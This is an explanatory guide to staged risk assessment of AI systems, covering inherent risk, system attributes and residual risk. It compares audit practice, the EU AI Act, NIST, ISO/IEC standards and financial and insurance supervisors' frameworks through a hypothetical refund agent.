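# Staged risk assessment for AI systems: inherent risk, system attributes and residual risk

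## What the three stages are and why they are kept apart

A staged risk assessment examines an AI system in a fixed order. The assessor first estimates how much harm a use of the system could do without counting any safeguards, then identifies which features of the system raise or lower that risk, and finally estimates how much risk remains once tested safeguards are in place. Government agencies and companies use these assessments to decide whether a system may go into service and under what conditions. The method predates its use on AI. Auditors of company accounts developed the main terms, and general risk managers and bank supervisors later adopted them.

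### The basic terms

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its consequence, which is how bad the event would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses the same two components. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can therefore get the same rating, which is one reason to record likelihood and consequence separately.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's AI agent handles 50,000 refund requests a year and pays refunds of up to €200 without approval.

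One harm here is money paid to people who never returned anything. Its likelihood depends on how many people try to get such a payment and how often the agent makes one. Its consequence is the money lost and any further effects of the loss.

A control is a safeguard that makes a harm less likely, smaller, or quicker to detect and stop. If the retailer checks each refund request against the warehouse's log of returned goods, false refunds become less likely. A daily report of unusual payments lets staff stop a run of bad payments sooner, although the report itself doesn't block any of them.

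A system attribute is a feature of the system as built and deployed that changes its risk. Examples are the agent's ability to pay without approval, its access to customer records, and whether the retailer can recover a payment. The line between attributes and controls is not sharp, since an approval step, once added, is a control. As a working rule, attributes describe what the system can do and access, while controls are measures added to limit harm.

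Inherent risk is the risk of using an AI system for a given purpose before the assessor accounts for the safeguards under assessment. Residual risk is the risk that remains afterward. The body responsible for the system then compares the residual risk with its risk tolerance, the level of risk it decided in advance to accept.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning error or fraud large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. Nobody can check every transaction, so the opinion may be wrong. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor wrongly approves misstated accounts.

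In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines three components. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to a material misstatement "before consideration of any related controls". Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it too. The classic audit risk model multiplies the three:

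audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, gives a numerical example. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at its maximum, 100%. If the company's controls catch about half of all material misstatements, control risk is 50%, and detection risk may be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5), or 10%. If the auditor does not rely on the controls, control risk is 100% and detection risk can be no higher than 5%. When the auditor expects to find no errors in the sample, lowering detection risk from 10% to 5% takes about 30% more items. Relying on controls therefore allows a smaller sample, but under AS 1101 the auditor must have evidence from testing those controls to rate control risk below the maximum.

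Multiplying the risks may give a misleading result. The PCAOB warns that the model leaves out factors that may matter. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reported a common criticism, that multiplying suggests the components are independent when many researchers and practitioners think they are not. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, identified another problem. The product gives the chance that a misstatement exists and every check misses it, but an auditor whose checks found nothing wants to know the chance that a misstatement exists given that result. When inherent risk is high, the product understates this chance considerably. For example, with an inherent risk of 75% and a 3% chance that all the checks miss, the product is 2.25%, but the chance the auditor cares about is 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.25), or about 8.3%.

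The audit model also maps only partly onto an AI assessment. Its first two factors fit, because inherent risk minus whatever the controls catch is very like residual risk. The third, detection risk, is the auditor's own chance of being wrong. An AI assessor who reports a low residual risk may also be wrong, but the rating does not include that chance.

The terms "inherent risk" and "residual risk" came into use outside auditing without the audit formula. In *The Orange Book* (2004), the British government's guide to risk management, HM Treasury told every department to distinguish clearly between the two and to judge both by likelihood and impact. The Treasury also used "control" more broadly than auditors, who mean a company's checks on its accounts. Its definition covered any internal response to a risk, including insuring against it or abandoning the activity.

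Bank supervisors built the distinction between inherent risk and net risk into their inspections. Canada's national supervisor, OSFI, evaluated the inherent risk in each significant activity of a bank and then the quality of the risk management applied to it, according to its *Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP) for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2010). Mondaq's *OSFI releases updated supervisory framework* describes how OSFI combined the two into a "net risk" for the activity. The generic framework in the Toronto Centre's *Development and Use of RBS Assessment Framework*, which draws on the practice of several countries, follows the same order, from inherent risks through risk management and governance to net risk.

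### What the order is for

Suppose the retailer skips the first stage and rates its agent only once, with all the safeguards in place. The assessor hears that a fraud screen checks every payment and so rates the risk "low", even though nobody may ever have tested the screen.

Auditors must now assess inherent risk and control risk separately, according to *ISA 315 (Revised 2019), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2022), a staff guide from the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. If an auditor does not plan to test the controls, the combined rating is the same as the inherent one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, makes the same separation. A strong control can lower the residual risk, but it does not change the inherent classification.

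Keeping both ratings also shows how much depends on the controls. Leslie compared a financial institution holding billions of dollars in marketable securities with a firm making concrete road supports that weigh at least two tons each. Both may lose very little to thieves, so a single rating taken after controls would make them look alike. But the financial institution relies on its vault and guards, and securities left on office tables would soon be stolen, whereas the concrete firm would be wasting money if it even built a fence.

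HM Treasury gave two reasons for recording inherent risk as well as residual risk. An organisation that knows only its residual risk does not know what its exposure will be if a control fails. It also cannot tell whether it is spending money to control a risk that was tolerable from the start. The second reason gets less attention in writing about AI, but it may well apply to a retailer that makes staff approve every €5 refund.

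The inherent risk rating also determines how thorough the later assessment must be. As inherent risk rises, international auditing standards call for more persuasive evidence, and Canada's bank supervisor expected stricter day-to-day controls. In Srivastava's method, the inherent rating determines whether a use counts as high-consequence and must therefore meet stricter evidence requirements. If assessors allocated effort by residual risk, a dangerous use documented as having strong safeguards would get the least scrutiny, even though a failed safeguard would do the most damage there.

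The order of the stages determines which evidence an assessor may use for each rating, but the assessor can still return to an earlier stage. The Treasury's guide says that managing risk is not a linear process, and the international audit guide describes risk assessment as iterative. For example, a test of the refund agent's controls might reveal a kind of fraud that nobody had listed, and the assessor would then go back and rate it.

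### Three definitions of inherent risk

Three current approaches differ on which safeguards "before safeguards" refers to, and the refund agent's assessment is different under each. Suppose that the retailer's payment system already screened all refunds for fraud when clerks approved them, and still does.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, guidance for Australian government bodies, defines inherent risk as the risk before any new or additional controls, assuming that existing baseline or standard controls are in place. The first rating therefore takes the old fraud screen into account. This rating describes a situation that could actually occur, and it helps with a manager's usual question of what more the organisation needs to do. The weakness of this definition is that a standard control may not work for the new system. A screen designed for a few dozen clerks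 may not cope with an agent that answers every request within seconds, and an assessor who presumes that it works is basing the first rating on an untested safeguard.

Inherent risk in R-BED is the potential consequence of a particular route to harm, given the authority and exposure the operator intends, before any deployment controls are credited. Srivastava defines deployment controls as safeguards that do not rely on the model's own judgment and that restrict the system's actions, limit the spread of damage, or help people notice and stop it sooner. The fraud screen therefore gets no credit at this stage. The €200 limit is still considered because it is part of the authority the retailer means to grant, but the software enforcing it is a control that needs testing. The definition emphasizes consequence much more than likelihood. R-BED is new, and Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated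 it empirically.

The third definition draws the boundary in a different place. CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* describes the redesigned assessment framework of the Australian state of New South Wales, to which CSIRO, the national science agency, contributed. The framework starts from what CSIRO calls intrinsic risks, which exist whether AI, traditional software or a human does the task, so replacing the clerks with an agent would not change the intrinsic rating. These risks depend on the purpose and domain of the use, whether its harms are irreversible, and who is affected and how vulnerable they are. The framework considers design risks separately, and these include the agent's freedom to pay without approval, hosting and the means of redress.

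CSIRO argues that this split lets experts in the field decide whether to pursue a use at all while technical staff work on making the design safer. That is an advantage, and of the three approaches, this one fits most naturally with a separate stage for system attributes. But rating a task without regard to who or what performs it has limits. NIST points out that AI systems perform tasks differently from people, which makes a human baseline hard to establish. One agent can make the same mistake in every similar request for a month, whereas the mistakes of thirty clerks would vary. This risk of repeated error barely exists when people do the work, so the intrinsic rating leaves it out, and the assessor has to catch it at the design stage.

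Under the New South Wales approach, the refund agent probably starts with a low rating, because paying refunds doesn't affect health or safety and the retailer can recover at least some of the money. Under R-BED it probably starts higher, because an agent acting alone with no screen behind it could pay many false claims before anyone noticed. Under the Australian Government's definition, the rating depends on how much the assessor trusts the old screen. All three ratings can be correct, so a "low" from one framework and a "medium" from another don't show which of two systems is more dangerous.

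An assessor can also make a mistake in the second stage by counting some of the agent's autonomy twice. The Digital Transformation Agency wants the inherent rating to reflect the intended scope and function of the use, and Srivastava includes the intended authority, so under either definition the first rating already includes some of that autonomy before the assessor raises the risk for it again.

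### The objection that inherent risk is imaginary

A refund agent with literally no controls would have no customer logins, no payment limits and no bank watching for fraud. Nobody has run such a system, so nobody has data on it, and it is unclear why a careful assessor should rate it.

Auditors have worried about this since the early 1980s. As Leslie recounts, the US standard SAS 39 left inherent risk out of its formula, in effect fixing it at 100%, on the grounds that the risk in the absence of controls was "difficult and potentially costly to quantify". SAS 47, its successor on audit risk, included inherent risk but had auditors use the maximum where evaluating it would take more effort than it saved. In 1983, two academic critics, Cushing and Loebbecke, proposed instead defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the company's controls.

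There is some evidence that practitioners take controls into account when they rate inherent risk. For *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?*, Miller, Cipriano and Ramsay (2012) surveyed and interviewed working auditors and found that they seemed to presume some effective controls, contrary to the definition in the standards. The sample was small, and these were auditors, not AI assessors. Still, if trained professionals with a written definition don't fully set controls aside, a product manager filling in a form is unlikely to do better.

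Leslie thought that auditors could often make the judgment, as the securities on the office tables suggest. He also rejected the inference that weak controls mean high inherent risk, because the concrete yard has little risk despite having hardly any controls. But he partly conceded the point, since he too included preventive controls in the auditor's starting estimate and kept separate only the controls that detect errors after they occur.

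The better reply to the objection is that an inherent rating is a stated assumption, not a forecast. To rank fifty proposed uses of AI, an assessor needs to set aside the same kinds of safeguard for each, and it does not much matter that the resulting situation is unreal. To find out how much a use depends on a control, the assessor has to imagine that control gone, and controls do fail. The assessor only has to imagine removing the safeguards whose value is in question, not logins or the criminal law. With software, the assessor can sometimes actually remove a safeguard, for example by switching off the fraud screen in a test copy of the system and counting what gets through. Srivastava recommends this comparison for measuring what a control contributes.

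This reply justifies using inherent risk to rank uses and to show how much they depend on controls. It does not justify stating inherent risk as a precise probability or a sum in euros without data. It also does not solve the problem that Miller and colleagues found, because a ranking is unreliable if each assessor assumes different controls without saying so. Assessors therefore have to record the assumed controls next to the rating, in words a second assessor could apply. For the refund agent, they might write that customer login and the €200 limit are in force, but that there is no fraud screen, check against the returns log or review by staff.

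## Choosing a framework among laws, standards and supervisory guidance

An assessor has to decide which controls to assume when rating a risk and how serious a harm must be to count as "high". A framework can settle some of these questions in advance. Some frameworks are law, some are guidance that supervisors apply when they inspect a firm, and others are standards that any organisation may adopt. Which ones apply depends mostly on where an organisation uses its system, what business it is in, and whether it built or bought the system, and often less on how much harm the system could do.

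No financial supervisor oversees the hypothetical retailer's refund agent, because the retailer is neither a bank nor an insurer. If the retailer sells to customers in the EU, the AI Act applies, and data protection law may require a separate assessment of what the agent does with personal data. If an insurer in Wisconsin used the same software to pay small claims, or a bank in Singapore used it to refund card fees, supervisors could ask them questions about inherent risk that nobody asks the retailer. Public bodies have their own tools, such as the Australian Government's tool, the New South Wales framework and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Developers of general-purpose models have an EU code of practice.

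### The risk classes of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A retailer that buys a refund agent is a deployer, and a retailer that builds and uses its own is both a provider and a deployer.

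The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. A 2026 amendment added certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to the bans, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet many requirements. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their intended use. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

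The Act requires disclosure for systems that talk to people or generate content, whether or not they are high-risk. It places few obligations on the remaining systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different systems.

A provider may treat a system in an Annex III field as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgment and can never use the exemption for a system that profiles people. A program that files job applications by date might qualify, but one that ranks applicants by their personal qualities would not.

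Annex III does not list paying refunds, so the retailer's agent is almost certainly not high-risk. The agent's provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act does not require the retailer to estimate how much the agent might pay to fraudsters, because the high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's own money.

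The class therefore takes the place of an inherent rating, but legislators set it in advance for a whole category of use. They did consider system attributes, as the Article 7 criteria for adding uses to Annex III include how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily its results can be reversed. But a provider does not score its own system on those criteria, so two systems with the same listed use normally get the same class even if one only advises and the other acts alone.

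### What Article 9 requires

The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. Article 9 of the Act sets out its steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
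3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on the market.
4. Adopt measures that target the identified risks.

The provider must first remove or reduce risks through the design, as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against the risks it can't remove, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It therefore can't use a warning in the manual in place of a feasible design change. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, although the Act doesn't set a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

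This is close to a staged assessment, since the provider estimates risks before choosing measures and then considers the risk that remains. However, Article 9 has no rating scale and no separate stage for system attributes. It also does not specify which existing safeguards the provider should assume in the second step, so two careful providers could reach different estimates for the same system.

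Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A deployer that gives the system too much authority or too few reviewers creates risks that the provider's file may not cover. Some deployers, including public bodies and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must themselves assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. For other deployers, the provider's file is useful evidence, but it is not an assessment of their own use.

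### The dates now in force

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the start date of most high-risk obligations, which had been 2 August 2026. Checklists written before July 2026 probably still give the old date. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

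The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (those in Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The later date covers AI in lifts and toys, for example, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The amendment kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The National Law Review warns organisations against treating the amendment as a general pause. Watermarking duties for AI-generated content, for instance, were delayed only until 2 December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may help assessors directly, because without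 such data it is hard to test whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

The lack of finished standards was one reason for the delay. According to Danish Standards, legislators wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the high-risk requirements took effect. Under Article 40, if a provider follows a harmonised European standard whose reference has appeared in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

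The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a standard on risk management, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft). Neither a draft nor a certificate for an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 gives a presumption of conformity. Before relying on a supplier's claim to follow "the AI Act standard", an assessor should check that the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal.

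### Fixed categories or scenarios

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli et al., 2024) criticises the Act for tying risk to broad fields of application. The field is a poor guide to how likely or severe a harm would be in a particular setting, so the Act may impose too many requirements on harmless systems in listed fields and too few on dangerous systems outside them.

They propose assessing scenarios in two stages. The assessor first estimates the size of the risk from the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the capacity to respond, an approach borrowed from research on climate risk. The assessor then applies a proportionality test, weighing the value that a restriction protects against the values it would harm, to decide whether the restriction is justified. For the refund agent, one scenario might be a fraud ring submitting hundreds of false claims overnight,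 and another might be the agent wrongly refusing a refund to a customer with little money. These scenarios have different victims and need different safeguards, but a single statement that the agent is not high-risk leaves out both.

The first argument for categories is that they are harder to manipulate. Under the Act, the provider usually does the assessment, and it saves a great deal of money if its system is not classed as high-risk. In a scenario assessment, a provider can shade many inputs in its own favour, and an inspector may struggle to prove any of them wrong. It is much harder to argue that a program for ranking job applicants is not an employment system. Categories also let a company know its duties before it has built anything, when it has no failure data from which to estimate probabilities.

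But categories give that certainty only if people can apply them. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, assessed 106 AI systems used in companies. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

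The institute worked from a draft of the Act, and its collection was not a random sample of the AI in use, so 40% is a poor estimate of the share of systems whose classification is unclear today. The final Act's exemption for systems without significant risk may have settled some cases, but it also requires a new judgment about what counts as significant. Still, the study weakens the claim that a list of uses removes the need for judgment.

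The two approaches can work together. The category determines which legal duties apply, and a provider may use scenarios to estimate risks under Article 9. The second step of that Article, which includes considering foreseeable misuse, is hard to carry out without them.

### What the voluntary standards supply

Organisations that are not legally required to rate their systems usually turn to NIST, the US standards agency, or to ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and open to any organisation. Its four functions are "govern", which covers responsibilities and policies; "map", which covers the context of a use and its possible impacts; "measure", which covers testing the system; and "manage", which covers deciding what to do about the risks. Organisations using the framework record the likelihood and magnitude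 of impacts and document the risk that remains.

NIST's framework does not include a rating scale or prescribe a risk tolerance. It can help an assessor avoid omissions, but the assessor can't use it to determine whether the refund agent is "medium" or "high". The text may also change, so an assessor who cites it should record the version. Slides by NIST (2026) list, among the tasks in the US government's AI Action Plan, revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and equity.

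The three main ISO/IEC documents do different jobs:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must assess risks, treat them, assess impacts on people, and have management accept what remains. Outside auditors can certify compliance.
- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) offers guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI and adds lists of AI-related objectives and sources of risk.
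- ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) offers guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society, including when to assess and what to document.

A 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, but the organisation chose its own risk criteria. The retailer could therefore hold a certificate and still run a refund agent that pays too many false claims, provided it had followed its own procedure and management had accepted the loss.

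ISO/IEC 23894 can lead an assessor to overlook harm to people outside the organisation. It builds on ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in practice these are usually the organisation's objectives. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer saves money, so an assessor who considers only the retailer's objectives might not list the refusal as a harm. ISO/IEC 42005 is a useful supplement because it starts from the people affected. None of these documents supplies a ready-made inherent rating or determines how much credit to give a control.

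### Financial supervisors

Singapore's guidelines are closer to a full staged assessment. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI.

An institution rates the risk materiality of each AI use by considering impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the possible effect on the institution, its customers and others. Complexity concerns the AI itself, and reliance is how much autonomy the institution gives it, taking human involvement into account. Inherent materiality is the rating before controls, and residual materiality is the rating after them. According to Fintech News Singapore's report on the 2025 draft, controls should be proportionate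 to the assessed materiality.

A Singapore bank using the refund agent might rate impact as moderate because of the €200 limit, complexity as high because the agent uses a language model, and reliance as high because it pays people without approval. This method already includes system attributes in the inherent risk rating, so assessing them again in a separate stage would risk counting them twice.

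MAS consulted on the draft guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists the draft's four parts as oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and capabilities. The draft proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters' *Singapore*. The final guidelines instead have two start dates: 7 October 2027 for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for those on life cycle controls and capabilities.

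The draft placed materiality ratings under the risk management systems and testing under the life cycle controls. During the year between the two dates, an institution may therefore have to produce ratings before it has to meet the full testing requirements. Readers of a residual rating from that year should ask what evidence supports the controls.

MAS guidelines are not law, and an institution that departs from them commits no offence. But MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses the institution's risk, so institutions have good reason to treat the guidelines as more than advice.

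On 17 April 2026, three US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that had applied to banks since 2011. The three were the Federal Reserve, the deposit insurer FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents they withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. An internal bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 therefore cites withdrawn guidance.

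The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as risk-based. The guidance applies to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, though the OCC adds that it may be relevant to smaller ones with significant model risk. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other AI models.

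Suppose a large US bank ran the refund agent together with a conventional machine-learning fraud screen. The guidance would cover only the screen, so the bank could have a well-documented control but no supervisory text on how to assess the agent that the control is meant to restrain.

American Banker criticised the guidance for leaving bankers to deal with many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own. The agencies' reason has some merit, because detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be obsolete. KPMG reports that the agencies also plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

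But excluding systems by type is a poor way to match scrutiny to risk. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, told US insurance commissioners that the labels "predictive", "generative" and "agentic" do not indicate how much is at stake, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). An agent that makes narrowly defined changes to insurance policies may need less governance than one that pays claims. Imsirovic also cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which found that the number of servers that let AI agents execute payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. If that is right, the US guidance leaves out a kind of system that is spreading quickly in finance.

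Despite the exclusion, a bank still has a general duty to operate safely. KPMG reports that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they will act when insufficient risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. A bank that deploys an agent therefore still needs a risk assessment, and must find a method for it outside the guidance.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, included AI in its rules on models instead. Its Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Each institution keeps an inventory of its models and rates the risk of each one, using factors that include the model's purpose, complexity and autonomy, the reliability of its data, and its effect on customers. The rating determines how strictly the institution must review, approve and monitor the model.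 As in Singapore, autonomy and complexity are part of the main rating rather than a separate stage.

### The US insurance commissioners' tool

US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has been developing a set of questionnaires that state regulators can use when they examine an insurer's AI. It called the set the AI Systems Evaluation Tool in earlier drafts and calls it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in version 5.0, from late August 2026. The supplement is optional for regulators and adds to their existing examination handbooks.

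The supplement has four exhibits. In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems and models by area of business, such as underwriting or claims, and separates models that directly affect consumers from those with a material financial impact. Regulators can also request an inventory showing the inherent risk level the insurer assigned to each model. Exhibit B covers governance, including how the company assesses autonomy and reversibility. Exhibit C covers high-risk models, including their limitations, testing and date of last test, and Exhibit D covers the data the models use, such as medical records and aerial photographs.

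A regulator may start with Exhibit A alone. If the answers show that the insurer's use of AI is limited or low in inherent risk, the regulator can stop there. A small insurer with a few low-risk tools then doesn't have to fill in three more questionnaires.

The weakness is that the insurer assigns the rating that can end the inquiry and sets the criteria for which models count as high-risk for Exhibit C. A company that counts an untested fraud screen as a control when it rates its claims agent "low" may avoid the questions that would have exposed the problem. Version 5.0 partly guards against this. It explains that inherent risk is the risk before controls, and regulators can request documents on how the company makes its ratings. A regulator should probably read those documents for at least a few models before relying on a "low" rating.

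The supplement also defines inherent risk narrowly, as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before internal controls, following the handbook for financial examiners. This omits harm to consumers, even though the supplement's stated purpose includes assessing it. If the refund agent paid the full €200 on all 50,000 requests, the total would be €10 million a year, which may be immaterial to a large insurer, but the agent could also wrongly refuse thousands of people. An insurer that applied the definition literally could rate the agent "low" in the inventory, although Exhibit A would still identify the risk through its separate columns for direct consumer impact.

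The supplement also defines residual risk, but no exhibit requests a residual rating. Regulators get descriptions of controls and tests and have to judge the remaining risk themselves.

Insurance trade groups heavily criticized the project in late 2025, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In a letter, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI, 2025) asked for a streamlined tool that would protect confidentiality. Twelve states then ran a pilot, planned for March to September 2026. Foley & Lardner warned insurers in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that some states could make participation mandatory and that confidentiality would depend on the states' examination powers. According to the NAIC's August minutes, some pilot states used the questionnaires within examinations they had already planned, while others sent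 them as a separate inquiry.

The life insurers wrote again in July 2026, after their members had some experience with the pilot. They argued that the definition of an AI system was broad enough to include fixed pricing formulas. They wanted regulators to exclude generalized linear models, a well-understood statistical technique that insurers have long used to set prices, arguing that these models are transparent and already subject to review. They also called on regulators to remove Exhibit D, which they considered burdensome and of little regulatory value, or at least limit it to high-risk systems.

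Version 5.0 accepted some of this. Regulators may now accept answers that an insurer has already given to another state, and the list of business areas no longer includes legal and compliance work. The NAIC kept generalized linear models because they too can cause unfair discrimination, but gave them their own columns in Exhibit A. A regulator can therefore see when an insurer uses nothing else and limit the inquiry. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a transparent formula can still produce unfair prices for some groups, and excluding the technique would repeat the bank supervisors' mistake of sorting by type. The NAIC also kept Exhibit D, with one fewer column. In its summary of the changes, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* presents the focus on inherent risk as a clarification.

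After the pilot, the NAIC planned two more rounds of comment and a possible vote at its national meeting in November. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists public meetings about the supplement on 8 October and 2 November, and a session of the responsible working group on 16 November. Because the text went through several versions in one year, and each state can add or change questions, an insurer should answer the version its regulator sends and record the version number.

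The NAIC is consulting until 30 December 2026 on a separate framework for vendors of data and models used in property and casualty insurance, according to its *Exposure Document Index*. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed requiring insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, whereas a questionnaire records an insurer's account of its controls on one date. Insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026).

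### Comparing the frameworks and choosing one

The table compares the frameworks by the stages they contain. "Attributes" means features such as autonomy and reversibility.

| Framework | Who is covered | Legal force | Order of stages | Are inherent risk, attributes and residual risk each rated? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems in the EU | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Class by use; then risks, measures and remaining risk, with testing before release | Inherent: class fixed by law. Attributes: no. Residual: acceptable or not | Provider, subject to public authorities; an outside body for some systems |
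| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | Map, measure, manage, with governance throughout | Inherent: no separate rating. Attributes: described. Residual: documented | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary; certification available | Assess risks and impacts, treat risks, accept the remainder | Inherent and attributes: no set rating. Residual: accepted by management | Management; an auditor certifies the management system |
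| ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation | Voluntary guidance | Identify, analyse, evaluate, treat, monitor | Left to the user | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation | Voluntary guidance | Describe the system and its uses, assess impacts, plan measures | Impacts and attributes described; no set ratings | The organisation |
| Singapore guidelines | All financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisory guidance, starting in October 2027 and October 2028 | Find AI uses, rate them, apply controls, rate what remains | Inherent: yes. Attributes: within the inherent rating. Residual: yes | The institution, under MAS supervision |
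| US bank guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; not generative or agentic AI | Non-binding supervisory guidance | Effort follows the risk of the model | Left to the bank | The bank, under its supervisor |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory guidance from May 2027 | List models, rate them, review, approve, monitor | One model risk rating that includes attributes | The institution, under OSFI supervision |
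| US insurance supplement, version 5.0 | Insurers that a state regulator selects | Optional for regulators; answers may be compulsory | Exhibit A, then B to D if needed | Inherent: yes, by the insurer. Attributes: described. Residual: no | The insurer rates; the regulator decides whether to continue |

An organisation under a binding framework has to start with that one, even if another has better stages, but it can add what is missing. For example, a provider of a high-risk system in the EU can rate each risk before and after controls within the Article 9 process, which gives it a documented reason for judging the residual risk acceptable. An insurer can prepare residual ratings that the exhibits don't require, since an examiner is likely to want to know what the controls achieve.

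When two frameworks apply to the same system, the assessor can usually reuse the evidence but not the ratings. One test of the fraud screen may support both the EU and Singapore files. But a "high" rating in Singapore combines impact, complexity and reliance, while "high-risk" in the EU is a legal class, and neither implies the other. A bank's refund agent could easily have high inherent materiality in Singapore and fall outside the EU's high-risk class.

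The retailer has more freedom because no framework requires it to rate the refund agent in stages. It can choose whichever frameworks fill the gaps in its own process. It could use ISO/IEC 42005 to list the people the agent may harm, including customers wrongly denied refunds, and then follow Singapore's sequence of rating the use, applying controls and rating it again. The retailer would still have to define "low", "medium" and "high" itself before anyone rates the agent, because none of the voluntary standards defines them.

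## Describing the system and listing the ways it can cause harm

Before the retailer can define a "high" risk, it has to decide what it is rating. "AI" is too broad, and so is the language model inside the refund agent, because the same model could write product descriptions, where a mistake means an awkward sentence, or issue refunds, where a mistake could send money to the wrong person.

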